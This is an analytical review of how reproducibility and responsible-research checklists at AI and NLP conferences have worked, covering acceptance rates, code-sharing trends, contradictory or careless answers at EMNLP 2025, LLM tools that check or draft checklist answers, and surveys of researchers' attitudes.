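Submissions with more Yes answers were more likely to be accepted. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by number of Yes answers and found that a linear fit explained about half of the variation in acceptance rates between groups (r² = 0.53).

Submissions with Yes for every answer did not fit this pattern. There were 664 of them, about 6% of the total, and their acceptance rate was below the overall 39.4% at all four conferences, by between 3.3 points at NAACL 2021 and 9.9 points at EMNLP 2020. Answering Yes throughout should mean that a team released its code, collected new data, searched systematically for good hyperparameters and reported all of it. Some teams do all this, but ticking every Yes is also a quick way to complete a compulsory form, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these answers did not match the papers. The form's only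 question for catching careless authors was whether the paper clearly described its model. Nearly everyone should answer Yes to that, so it can catch people who tick No or N/A throughout but not those who tick Yes.

At NAACL 2021, authors could leave items on the form blank. The 89 submissions that left the whole form blank had an acceptance rate 24 percentage points below the overall rate.

Reviewers evidently did not reward Yes answers for their own sake. But the link between Yes answers and acceptance doesn't show that the checklist improved anyone's paper, because every author in the data had to fill it in and there is no group without a checklist for comparison. A careful team with time to spare will report more details and write a better paper with or without a checklist. The type of paper matters too, since a linguist with a theoretical argument will answer N/A to many items and face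 different reviewers from someone who trains models.

The advantage on any one item was also small. Averaged over all items, submissions that answered Yes had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate, and those that answered No were 0.7 points below it. Submissions with and without a link to code had nearly the same acceptance rate, even though reviewers rated those with code as more reproducible, by 0.3 on a five-point scale. On three items (validation performance, summary statistics and the description of newly collected data), submissions that answered Yes were accepted slightly less often than average.

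Authors could also omit basic information and still have their papers accepted. In 650 submissions, the authors had collected new data and admitted that they did not describe how. When authors neither described how they collected new data nor shared it, reviewers accepted 28.9% of the submissions. The benefits of good reporting therefore seem to come mostly after publication, which gives authors focused on the deadline less reason to care about them.

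Reviewers themselves thought fairly well of the form. At NAACL and ACL in 2021, 60% found the answers somewhat useful and 17% very useful.

### Code at NeurIPS 2019

The 2019 NeurIPS programme is harder to interpret because the organisers introduced the checklist together with a code policy and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Under the policy, they expected anyone who presented experiments with a new algorithm to release code by the deadline for the final version, but they did not enforce this. They also accepted rewritten code in place of the original, and code that needed private data or special hardware to run.

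Authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of papers at submission, and at least one reviewer found it for 27.7%. By the final version, 74.4% of accepted papers had code. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, compared this share with those at the previous year's conference and ICML 2019.

| | Code policy | Checklist | Code at submission | Code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | None yet | Trial, with final versions only | No figure | Under 50% |
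| ICML 2019 | Optional | None | 36% | 64% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, not enforced | Compulsory | 38.8% claimed, 27.7% found | 74.4% |

ICML is a useful comparison because it had no checklist. In *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy*, program chairs Chaudhuri and Salakhutdinov told authors that submitting code was "completely optional". Magnusson and colleagues report that 64% of final papers still had code. More than half of the increase seen at NeurIPS therefore also occurred at ICML, without a checklist. The remaining ten-point difference could reflect NeurIPS's firmer policy, its checklist, a few more months of a rising trend, or differences between the people who submit to the two conferences.

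The policy is a more likely cause than the checklist. It dealt specifically with code in the final version, and the organisers announced that they would count the accepted papers that ignored it. Only one item on the checklist asked for a link to code. The trial of the previous winter also suggests that the checklist had less effect. Researchers with accepted NeurIPS 2018 papers filled in an early version of it when they submitted their final papers, and fewer than half of those papers had code. The checklist may still have contributed, but the 74.4% figure is poor evidence that it did.

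Reviewers often paid little attention to code, which may explain part of the gap between what authors claimed and what reviewers found. Reviewers noted in 5,298 reviews that code was available, but they had looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. Some authors may also have meant that they would release the code later. Comments on the NLP forms show that some authors there meant this. Company teams in particular tended to release code with the final version rather than at submission.

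For 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, so at most 11% had no experiments to describe. Yet for 36%, authors said that error bars did not apply to their results. At least a quarter of all submissions therefore seem to have had experimental results for which the authors considered error bars irrelevant. In most of these cases, "No" would have been a more accurate answer than "not applicable".

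Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme affected the quality of the work or of the papers, and they listed whether the checklist benefits authors as an open question.

### The longer trend

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, five of the largest AI conferences. For each paper with experiments, the model recorded whether seven details were present. As a test, the researchers labelled 160 papers by hand, and the model's labels closely matched theirs on most of the details. They then fitted one trend line to the years before each conference introduced its checklist and another to the years after.

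The share of papers with open code rose from 13% to 69% over the decade, but the rise began well before the checklists, and at NeurIPS it was no faster after 2019 than before. Across all seven details at all five conferences, the trend was steeper after the checklist in 15 of 35 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. Coakley and colleagues conclude that the checklists did not speed up the improvement. They suggest that the checklists and the improvement may both have come from the same movement towards open science.

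The test counts a trend that steepened by eleven points a year the same as one that steepened by a third of a point. It can also miss a sudden jump, and ICML has only two years of data after its checklist was introduced. Open datasets were already so common that their growth had to slow. ICLR had only an optional statement during this period, not a compulsory checklist. NeurIPS has the oldest checklist and the longest record after it, and its own figures are more informative than the pooled result.

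| Detail in NeurIPS papers | Change per year, 2014–2018 (percentage points) | Change per year, 2019–2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | +0.8 | +11.7 |
| Experimental setup | −0.8 | +3.1 |
| Division of data for training and testing | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| Software versions | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Pseudocode | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| Open code | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Open datasets | +2.8 | +1.6 |

Reporting improved faster after 2019 for all five details that authors can supply by writing something down, but not for the two that require them to use or release open material. This split alone proves little, since seven coin tosses produce five or more heads about 23% of the time. But the hardware figure is much too large to be explained by chance, and hardware reporting also picked up at the other four conferences after they introduced their requirements. The hardware result also fits the NLP results,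 where computing details were among the items that rose.

The checklist may well have made papers more likely to report their hardware. Few authors had a reason to mention their processors before 2019, and since few have a reason to hide them, a reminder is enough to get them reported. Sharing code is harder because it takes days of tidying and sometimes a lawyer's approval, and a reminder doesn't change that. Part of the increase in hardware reporting may still be an artefact, because NeurIPS prints the completed checklist with the paper, and the language model could have found processors that were named only there.

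Code sharing has declined more recently. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers from 2021 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. The share with public code fell markedly at all five in 2025, and the fall at CVPR and ICLR had begun in 2023. NeurIPS authors were still answering questions about code every year during this period. Based on their experience, Hicsonmez and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of time to clean up programs, developers who leave, and companies that refuse to release anything. An author in any of these situations can truthfully answer No to the question about code and proceed with the submission.

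Studies count shared code differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. Coakley and colleagues' model counted any link to code in the text of a paper, and found one in 69% of papers with experiments in 2024. *Paper2Code*, a 2025 paper on generating programs from research articles, gives a lower share for the same year, 19.5% at three of these conferences, because it counts only papers with a link to the code-hosting site GitHub in the abstract. Neither method involves opening the link.

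### Whether the results reproduce

This reporting is meant to let others get the same result, but no published study seems to have tested whether papers with fuller checklists reproduce better. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), on computational social science, says more generally that most research on checklists judges them by reporting quality, not by attempts at reproduction.

The nearest evidence comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, for which Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) chose 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each one whose data they could get. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that came with code and data, and 33% of those that came with data alone. Poor documentation of the code made little difference as long as the code was available, but poor documentation of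 the data did matter, which is a point in favour of checklist items on how researchers split and processed their datasets.

These percentages are based on only six of seven papers and five of fifteen. The true rate for papers with code and data could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. Coakley and colleagues nevertheless applied both rates to their whole collection and estimated that the reproducible share of AI research rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, though they call the estimate highly uncertain. Even if it is right, most of the gain comes from open code, which spread no faster at NeurIPS after the conference introduced a checklist.

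An older experiment gives more support to the idea behind checklists. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5%. Pineau and colleagues report that the rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. If a few answers from the authors can make a method reproducible, the paper lacked information that a good checklist might have prompted them to include. But authors who trust their results are probably also quicker to reply, so the gap exaggerates what better reporting could do.

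Released code often fails to run. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested 100 packages of code and data from ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. Of these, 40 ran fully, 24 ran in part, and 36 could not be run. Results were worse in a study described by *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025), a review. Researchers in that study failed to run more than half of the packages from nearly 300 machine learning papers at top security conferences. Both fields differ from mainstream AI, but all three share many practical problems, such as missing files and instructions.

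The NeurIPS organisers published tips for releasing code, including a request for a file that lists the other software a program needs. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) compares code from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and finds that such files are no more common at NeurIPS than at the other two. The request was specific, useful and easy to follow, but it made no visible difference. Unlike the hardware question, it was advice that authors could miss, and they never had to say whether they had followed it.

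*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who invented the results can fill in a checklist as easily as anyone else. Hicsonmez and colleagues therefore propose that authors submit their experiment logs, the model's raw outputs and the script that scores them, so that a reviewer can recalculate the reported numbers. In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. Authors could no longer meet the requirement just by ticking a box, though they could still forge the output files.

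## How carefully authors answer ethics checklists

For years outsiders could seldom check how carefully authors answered checklists, because most language-processing conferences showed the answers only to reviewers. In 2025 EMNLP published the completed checklists of its accepted papers. Many of the answers are short and some contradict each other, although several of the worst figures researchers have drawn from them look less serious on closer inspection. Authors can also now have a language model write their answers, so a long answer that looks careful can take little effort.

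### The questions on the ACL form

ACL conferences use the Responsible NLP Checklist, which authors complete when they submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review. It has 23 questions in five parts. Each part has a parent question and sub-questions about the details. In parts B to E, the parent question determines whether the sub-questions apply.

| Part | Parent question, shortened | Sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
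| A | None to decide, since the part applies to every submission | Limitations; potential risks |
| B | Did you use or create code, datasets, models or other "scientific artifacts"? | Credit to creators; licences; intended use; personal or offensive content; documentation; basic statistics |
| C | Did you run computational experiments? | Computing resources; experimental setup; statistics on results; software packages |
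| D | Did you use human annotators (people who label data) or study human participants? | Instructions; recruitment and pay; consent; approval by an ethics board; demographics |
| E | Did you use AI assistants? | Information about their use |

On the ACL form, authors who answer Yes to a sub-question must name the section of the paper that contains the information. Those who answer No must explain the omission or supply the missing information on the form. Sub-questions need no explanation if the authors answered No or N/A to the parent question. N/A is the quickest answer because it never needs an explanation, whereas NeurIPS requires a sentence even for N/A.

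The question on risks comes with much longer guidance, which authors will miss if they read only the form. In it, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to consider who might benefit from the work and who might be hurt when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it. Approval from an ethics board does not excuse them from discussing effects on society. But the organisers expect many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, and they encourage a discussion only where authors "see a path" to an application.

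In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (11 June 2025), the organisers told authors planning to "commit" a paper to EMNLP that the completed checklist would appear with any accepted paper. They hoped people would think more carefully if they knew the whole field could read their answers. But authors commit a paper only after submitting it to ACL Rolling Review, so many had probably completed the checklist before they heard it would become public. The EMNLP answers are therefore weak evidence on whether publicity makes authors more careful.

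### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists for 3,214 papers. Of these, 1,809 were from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, which takes papers with a narrower contribution or a less thorough evaluation. Each checklist has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers.

Jinnath and Zhao had to extract the answers from PDF forms. Conversion software misread the tick boxes and scattered the explanations, and their first attempt was about 75% accurate. They eventually gave a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, the extracted text of each form for the explanations and a picture of it for the boxes. They then checked the results for 71 forms, 2,911 items in all, against the originals by hand and found three errors, so misreadings can't account for much of what they report.

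Unanswered questions create a bigger uncertainty. ACL conferences publish the forms with a separate symbol for boxes left empty, but Jinnath and Zhao sorted all 73,922 answers into Yes, No and N/A. If the EMNLP forms had empty boxes, they must have been counted in one of those three categories. Other ACL conferences do have forms with empty boxes. In *Responsible NLP Checklist*, for example, Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2026) answered only the item on limitations and left everything after it blank, including the question on risks. The checklist accompanies a survey of language technology for social good. A survey involves no experiments, so N/A would have been the right answer to many of the blank questions, but hardly to the one on risks.

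In the EMNLP main track, 57.8% of answers were Yes, 11.3% No and 30.9% N/A. The Findings figures were within about two points of these. Authors answered Yes least often to the question on risks and to the questions in part D on human annotators. Jinnath and Zhao treat Yes as compliance and conclude that authors neglect ethics. This is unfair for part D, because a team that used no annotators has no pay or consent to report, and the low share of Yes answers may mostly reflect how few papers involve annotators. The question on risks is a better test because it applies to every submission.

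### No risks, or no discussion of risks

On that question, 53% of authors did not answer Yes. Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as dismissing the risks of their work, but the figure includes N/A answers as well as No. They count 223 No answers that called for an explanation, or 12% of the main-track forms. By subtraction, about 41%, or roughly 740 teams, must have answered N/A or left the box empty. So more than three quarters of the responses they describe as dismissals did not require authors to write anything.

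N/A makes little sense as a literal answer here, because a paper either discusses risks or does not. Authors presumably meant that their work had no risks worth discussing. Some will have been right, and the guidance on foundational research partly supports them. But 41% is high compared with NeurIPS in 2020, where authors had to write a sentence in the paper itself to opt out and only 10% of papers did so. The ACL form required only a click. Reading a random sample of 100 papers marked N/A would show roughly how many had good reason for that answer.

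A No is easier to defend, because on this question it means only that the paper doesn't discuss any risks. Jinnath and Zhao write of authors "who claim their work carries no risks", but answering No doesn't make that claim. It may be a frank admission, and the explanation may even list the risks, as it did for the paper on recommendation-system agents whose authors answered No to NeurIPS. Of the 223 No answers, 38 (about 17%) had no explanation, the highest share for any question. Those 38 teams, 2% of the main track, clearly broke the rules.

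Some of the 47% of teams that answered Yes may have done so incorrectly. Jinnath and Zhao found papers that cited their "Limitations" section as the discussion of risks, although the section covered only technical weaknesses. They do not say how many. Their software can match most of the references on the forms to the text of the section, so they could have checked how often a Yes was accurate, but they ran out of time. The 47% is therefore the share of teams that say they discussed risks, and how many did so usefully is still unknown.

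### Judging an explanation by its length

Jinnath and Zhao also measured the length of the explanations for No answers. Across all the questions in the main track, 2,074 No answers required an explanation. They called an explanation adequate if it had more than ten words and brief if it had one to ten. By this standard, 44.9% were inadequate, with 721 brief and 213 empty.

About one in ten explanations were empty, which is a failure by any standard, but brief explanations are not necessarily inadequate. Jinnath and Zhao give this answer to the question about licences as an example of a proper explanation: "The artifacts are used with their original license." At eight words, it would fail their own length test, and they acknowledge that a ten-word explanation can be perfectly good. The test is just as likely to pass a bad explanation, since an author can write thirty words about the importance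 of responsible research without explaining anything.

The measure is especially misleading for comparing questions. Authors answered No 324 times on the use of AI assistants and 223 times on risks, and they left the explanation blank far less often on AI assistants (3.1%). Jinnath and Zhao take this to mean that people defend their use of AI more readily than the effects of their work. But saying that you used a chatbot only to correct grammar is easier than explaining why a paper doesn't discuss its risks, which takes more thought and may be embarrassing. The two counts also leave out everyone who answered N/A.

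Jinnath and Zhao also looked at the references in Yes answers. For each form, they divided the number of references to sections by the number of different sections cited. The median was 2.25 references per section. In 132 forms the figure was above four, and in the worst case authors made more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. Jinnath and Zhao call this repetition lazy. It gives a reviewer more to search through, but ACL Rolling Review expressly allows authors to cite one section for several questions. Most papers also describe their models, settings and software in the same place, so a short paper could score badly because it is well organised.

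### Contradictory answers

Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness than poor explanations, because identifying them doesn't require judging what a good explanation looks like. Jinnath and Zhao counted forms on which authors answered No to a parent question and Yes to one of its sub-questions. They report the share as 6% of all checklists in their abstract, but as 15.5% of main-track forms (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% of Findings forms in their results.

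The share of forms with contradictions is 15.5% for the main track, or about 17% for both tracks together. The 6% figure cannot be right, because the 281 main-track forms with contradictions would be 8.7% of the full 3,214 even if no Findings paper had one. The breakdown by part also supports the higher figure. Contradictions appeared on 171 forms in part B, 77 in part D, 50 in part C and 12 in part E. These add up to 310, more than 281, because some forms had contradictions in more than one part.

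Suppose a team answers No to part D, on whether it used human annotators or participants, and Yes to the sub-question on whether an ethics board approved its data collection. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- The team did use participants and ticked the wrong box on the parent question. The approval is real, but a reviewer who sees the No may skip the rest of part D and never ask about pay or consent.
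- The team used no participants and ticked Yes down the page. The approval does not exist.
- The team reused data that other researchers had collected from people with an ethics board's approval. Both answers then make sense to the team, although they break the rules of the form.

The form alone does not show which of these is true, so a reviewer would have to look for the approval in the paper. Part B has the most contradictions, probably for a reason like the third. An author who has used someone else's dataset may answer No because they don't consider it a "scientific artifact", then say that the paper cites the dataset's creators. So the 15.5% includes misunderstandings as well as inattention, though reading the guidance would have prevented most of the misunderstandings.

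Even a form that passes both of Jinnath and Zhao's tests can have answers that do not match the notes explaining them. Martinelli, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, answered almost every question and wrote fairly long notes for a paper in the Findings of EACL 2026, ACL's European conference. The paper presents a benchmark that human annotators helped build. They answered Yes when asked whether they had discussed the annotators' consent, but in the note they wrote about anonymous identifiers and did not mention consent. They also answered Yes to the question on demographics, then explained that they had recorded only whether an annotator was an expert or a layperson. They answered No to the question on protecting personal information, but described in the note how they protected it.

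The team evidently did not rush the checklist. They answered No on error bars because their baseline system produces the same result on every run, which is a sound reason. Anyone who reads their notes can learn fairly precisely what they did and did not do. Studies of compliance mostly count the checked boxes instead, which in this case would misrepresent consent and demographics in one direction and privacy in the other.

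Jinnath and Zhao conclude that the checklist does not adequately promote responsible research. Their data can't show this because, as in the earlier NLP data, there is no group without a checklist. A rate of 47% would be a large improvement if 20% of teams would have discussed risks unprompted, but no improvement if half would have. Comparing the main track with Findings doesn't help, since both used the same form. The sample also contains only accepted papers, so the most careless submissions may be missing. The study does show that many authors complete the form without reading it closely, which fits the all-Yes forms that Magnusson and colleagues found at earlier conferences.

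The simplest remedy Jinnath and Zhao propose is to disable the sub-questions once an author declines the parent question. This would prevent contradictory answers, but it would not make authors more attentive, and readers would lose one of the few visible signs of haste. Their suggestion that reviewers look harder at papers without a discussion of risks is more promising, though it adds to reviewers' work. They also propose a minimum word count, which authors could easily meet with a language model.

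### Testing Yes answers with GPT-4

In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) compared 119 checklist answers from 15 NeurIPS papers with the papers themselves. The authors had answered Yes each time, and Liu and Shah recorded what each answer should have been. They then put the same questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, along with the relevant sections of the paper. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

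The authors gave 119 Yes answers, of which 103 (86.6%) were right and 16 were wrong. Because the sample is small, the true rate of wrong answers could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%, and the uncertainty is even greater because the answers come from only 15 papers. Still, this is one of the few direct measurements of how reliable Yes answers are, and it suggests that most are true.

GPT-4's answers were also right in 86.6% of cases, but a program that always answered Yes would have scored the same, since the authors had answered Yes every time. A more important test is whether GPT-4 found the authors' 16 wrong answers, and it disagreed with 12 of them. It also made 16 errors of its own, about 12 of which must have been objections to correct answers, so roughly half its objections were false alarms. That rate is tolerable for authors, who can check an objection to their own paper in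 a minute. But a conference that rejected papers because of these objections would punish about as many honest authors as careless ones.

Half of GPT-4's errors were on questions that could not be answered from the text alone, for example because the information was in a figure. Newer models can read figures (Jinnath and Zhao used GPT-5.4 mini on pictures of tick boxes), so they would probably do better on the same test.

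### The NeurIPS 2024 assistant

In 2024, NeurIPS authors could try a similar check before they submitted. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built the tool and describe it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. For each of the 15 checklist questions, it sent GPT-4 the paper, the question, the official guidance, and the authors' answer and justification. GPT-4 returned comments and a score, and the tool marked the answer as either raising no significant concerns or needing improvement. Only the authors saw the results, so an honest attempt could not count against them.

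Authors submitted 184 different papers to the assistant, some more than once, for a total of 234 submissions. NeurIPS received 17,491 papers that year, according to the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into peer review, so about 1% went through the assistant. Afterward, 63 people completed 78 survey responses. About 70% of these people found the assistant useful, and about 70% said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers.

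The participants volunteered for extra work in the days before a deadline, and most submissions brought no reply to the survey. Goldberg and colleagues found that those who replied and those who did not had similar expectations of the tool before using it. This is somewhat reassuring, but people disappointed by the tool may still have been less likely to reply. Among those who did reply, enthusiasm fell after they used the tool, by about 20 percentage points on whether its suggestions were useful.

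Thirty-five survey replies described specific revisions that authors planned to make. The most common, in 14 replies, was to improve the justifications on the checklist. In six, authors said they would add details about experiments, data or computing, and two authors intended to correct a wrong answer. The survey questions were about changes to the manuscript, so authors had little occasion to mention changes to the research itself, and the deadline was so close that they had hardly any time to make them.

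The researchers could also see what some authors did, because in 40 cases an author submitted the same paper twice. One resubmission was identical to the original, and in the other 39 the author had changed at least one justification. More than half of the changed justifications had at least doubled in length. In 22 cases authors changed an answer, usually only one. In three of those cases, they changed the answer on broader impacts from N/A to Yes.

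Those three cases are the most interesting for judging whether a prompt can affect how authors treat harm. The authors may have first decided that the question did not apply, then written a discussion because the assistant flagged their answer, in which case the tool improved the reporting. Or they may have noticed that a sentence already in the paper would do. Goldberg and colleagues compared the forms and not the manuscripts, so either is possible. They also had no randomly chosen group without the assistant, and authors revise a great deal in the last week anyway.

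The assistant gave every submission at least 8 "needs improvement" marks out of 15, and gave more than half of them 12 or more. With that many objections, an author cannot easily tell the serious ones from the rest. Of the 52 replies that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. In one case, the word "interpretability" led the assistant to treat the study as having human subjects. Five authors found the advice useful but had no room in the paper to follow it.

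The model was least consistent when scoring the question on whether the research conformed to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. When Goldberg and colleagues ran the same paper through the tool repeatedly, the scores for every other question varied less between runs than between papers. Scores for the ethics question varied about as much between runs as between papers, so an author's score depended as much on chance as on the paper. This is not very surprising, since a paper seldom contains the evidence needed to answer the question. For example, the model cannot verify from the manuscript alone whether a team paid its annotators properly, so its score has to rest on what the authors report.

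The tool's scores were also easy to inflate. When the researchers had another language model rewrite the justifications but left the papers unchanged, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

### Answers drafted by software

*ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024) presents a program, since renamed ConfReady, that drafts answers to the ACL checklist. An author uploads the paper's source file. The program splits it into sections, finds the passages most relevant to each question, and has a language model answer after instructing it to behave like the paper's author. The program takes 44 seconds on average. The author then corrects the draft and exports it. The program leaves part E, on the use of AI assistants, for the author to answer.

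Galarnyk and colleagues want the tool to help authors reflect. They note that authors often complete the checklist at the last moment, so a draft to react to might be an improvement. They tested the tool with 13 people, almost all graduate students. 92% found it useful and easy to use, and 77% thought it gave the information they expected. But each participant tried it on a randomly chosen published paper by someone else, so they could judge whether it was convenient but not whether it would have made them think about their own work. The study also didn't measure accuracy, because the available source files often differed from the published papers that the human answers were written for.

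A program can draft a serviceable justification for a Yes, since it only has to find the section that lists the hardware or the licence, and the author can quickly confirm it. A No is harder because the form requires authors to explain why they left something out or to supply what is missing, and the uploaded file contains neither. Only the authors know whether they omitted the risks because they saw none, ran out of space or never thought about them. The program writes a justification anyway, but however good the model is, it can only guess at the reason. If the guess is plausible, the authors can accept it without asking themselves why they omitted the risks.

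Nobody seems to have measured how many authors let a language model complete their checklists. Part E of the ACL form covers AI assistance with research, coding and writing, but authors need not say whether a model also filled in the form. Goldberg and colleagues cite an estimate that by January 2024 authors had used a language model to significantly modify 17.5% of computer science abstracts. The share is surely higher by now, and people who let a model rewrite their abstract, the part of a paper that most readers see, are unlikely to insist on writing the checklist themselves. Jinnath and Zhao mention a set of 1,975 checklists from ACL 2023, when such tools were new. Someone could make a rough estimate by comparing the justifications in those checklists with the EMNLP 2025 ones and looking for phrases that language models favour.

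### What a prompt to reflect is worth when a machine answers it

ACL Rolling Review describes the checklist as "a point of reflection for the authors". Whether it matters that a machine completes it depends on the question. Someone who wants to rerun an experiment needs to know which processors the team used, and doesn't care who typed the answer. If software makes such answers more complete, it helps readers and saves authors a chore. But much of the purpose of the question on risks is to make the authors think. A model can produce a competent paragraph on bias and misuse for nearly any paper. If authors paste it in unread, they improve the paper's reporting without thinking any further about its risks.

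However, a language model could help some authors reflect. Authors working on their own in 2020 and 2021 kept returning to the same few topics. A model trained on a large amount of writing about the harms of technology could well suggest a danger that a team had missed, and an author who reads the suggestion and is bothered by it has reflected more than one who ticked N/A. Authors who would have spent two minutes on the form lose less reflection by using a model than those who would have worked through the guidance and found something specific to their own method.

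Much therefore depends on whether the authors or the model write first. The NeurIPS assistant commented on answers that authors had already written, so they had to commit to an answer before seeing its comments. ACL Ready supplies the answer first, and an author under pressure has a strong incentive to accept it. A conference could easily test the difference by randomly assigning volunteers either to write their own answers and then receive comments, or to start from a machine's draft. A few weeks later, it would ask them, without warning, to name their paper's main risks. If those who started from a draft remembered less, that would be a drawback of letting the model write first.

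Both tools also come late in a project. ACL's *Researchers*, a page of ethics guidance, recommends using the checklist in every project and to help formulate the research question. But ACL Ready needs a paper's source file, and NeurIPS announced its assistant eight days before the abstract deadline. A program that read a two-page project plan and prompted the team to consider who might be hurt would have a better chance of changing what the team does. Current models could easily do this, but neither study tried it.

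## What researchers say the requirements did to their work

Impact statements and checklists record what authors wrote, but not what a team discussed or nearly did, so several groups have surveyed or interviewed researchers. Nearly all respondents say that thinking about harm matters, but few do it before they have to fill out a form. When they remember changing a project, it was usually for another reason, such as complaints from users or an adviser's veto. The samples are small and consist of volunteers, who probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, so the field may well do less than these answers suggest.

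### Writing the first impact statements

In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, asked researchers about the broader impact statement that NeurIPS had just made compulsory. They circulated an anonymous questionnaire on social media, Slack channels and email lists, and fifty people answered. Most were academics, a third were graduate students, and 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

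The vast majority of those 37 spent less than two hours on the statement. Thirty-one wrote it without help from outside their team of co-authors, and almost half did not find it challenging. Abuhamad and Rheault give no figure for when in the project people wrote it, but NeurIPS announced the rule only in early 2020, so many projects must already have been under way.

More than 75% of the submitters believed that the statements had not affected decisions on papers, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. Even so, 16 of the 37 were confident that theirs met the requirement, perhaps because they thought it demanded very little. Some comments were scornful ("If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels"), and one respondent expected authors to copy from earlier years' papers. Others valued having to reflect on the effects of their work.

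These figures are rough because the 37 submitters represent more than 9,000 submissions. Of the respondents, 56% said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement and 44% said it was, a difference of six people that could easily be chance. The sample also seems to lean towards successful authors. Most of those who spent less than an hour on their statement reported an acceptance, while NeurIPS accepted only about a fifth of submissions that year. Some may have submitted several papers, which would explain part of the gap.

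The NeurIPS program chairs also surveyed 2020 authors. Beygelzimer and colleagues drew on that survey, workshop discussions and conversations with researchers to conclude that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. This conclusion is hard to check because they combined the sources and published no numbers from the survey. Abuhamad and Rheault's results support the finding that authors wanted guidance, since 92% of their respondents said examples would have helped them most. Those respondents may have wanted to learn from the examples how to think about harm, or they may have wanted text they could copy.

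### Compulsory ethics sections in security research

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski, 2026) reports a similar mixture of appreciation and resentment in the neighbouring field of computer security and privacy. It draws on interviews with 20 people from the field's four leading conferences, one of which, USENIX Security, had made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. Ten interviewees were senior researchers who had helped run the conferences, and ten were junior researchers, mostly PhD students.

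The interviewees named four purposes for ethics requirements: limiting harm to people outside the field, raising awareness within it, guiding individual authors, and protecting the field's reputation. Eighteen of the 20 mentioned awareness or guidance. The other two, who spoke only of preventing harm and avoiding legal liability, thought the existing rules had achieved their goals. So people can disagree about whether a requirement has worked because they want different things from it.

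More than half of the researchers said writing an ethics section helped them reflect. One recalled thinking "more about ethics than I did for any other conference" when submitting to USENIX Security in 2025, and has since used that thinking as a starting point for later papers. This is the clearest account in these studies of a requirement influencing a researcher's thinking beyond the paper being submitted, but it comes from one person.

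Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior interviewee warned that strict enforcement would encourage this, just as requiring complicated passwords led people to reuse them. Half the interviewees complained that the guidelines change from year to year.

People tend to present themselves well when asked about ethics, so copying is probably more common than these interviews suggest. Hantke and colleagues also warn that the researchers most interested in ethics were probably the most willing to be interviewed.

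### What made researchers change a project

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) covers the whole course of a project, drawing on interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. They thought about consequences when a grant application, an IRB or a conference required it, and otherwise in passing, if someone raised a concern at a meeting. Four said they spent no time on it.

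Yet 18 of the 20 researchers had seen their own research have unintended consequences, and 13 said this had affected their later decisions. Three adjusted the project, three found a new research direction, three dropped a project or an idea, and five brought in experts (one person did two of these).

In the cases that Do and colleagues describe, researchers usually changed their work in response to an event. One changed topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project. Another put more work into moderating content after people testing an app saw material they found inappropriate. A PhD student's adviser turned down an idea at the start because the adviser saw harmful uses for it. These researchers also thought about consequences when filling out forms, but they did so late and only briefly.

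Attitudes to reproducibility have also changed more clearly than practice. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to 149 researchers in language processing and machine learning in 2022 and to another 149 in 2024, matching the two groups by field and by the share of students. In 2024, 97% thought work in their field should be easy to recreate, and 9% were happy with how the field handled reproducibility. When Thomson and colleagues pooled the questions by theme, they found significant increases in awareness and in attempts to reproduce research, but the increase in researchers' efforts to make their own work reproducible was not significant. No single question on views or practice showed a significant change, so even the significant increases are modest.

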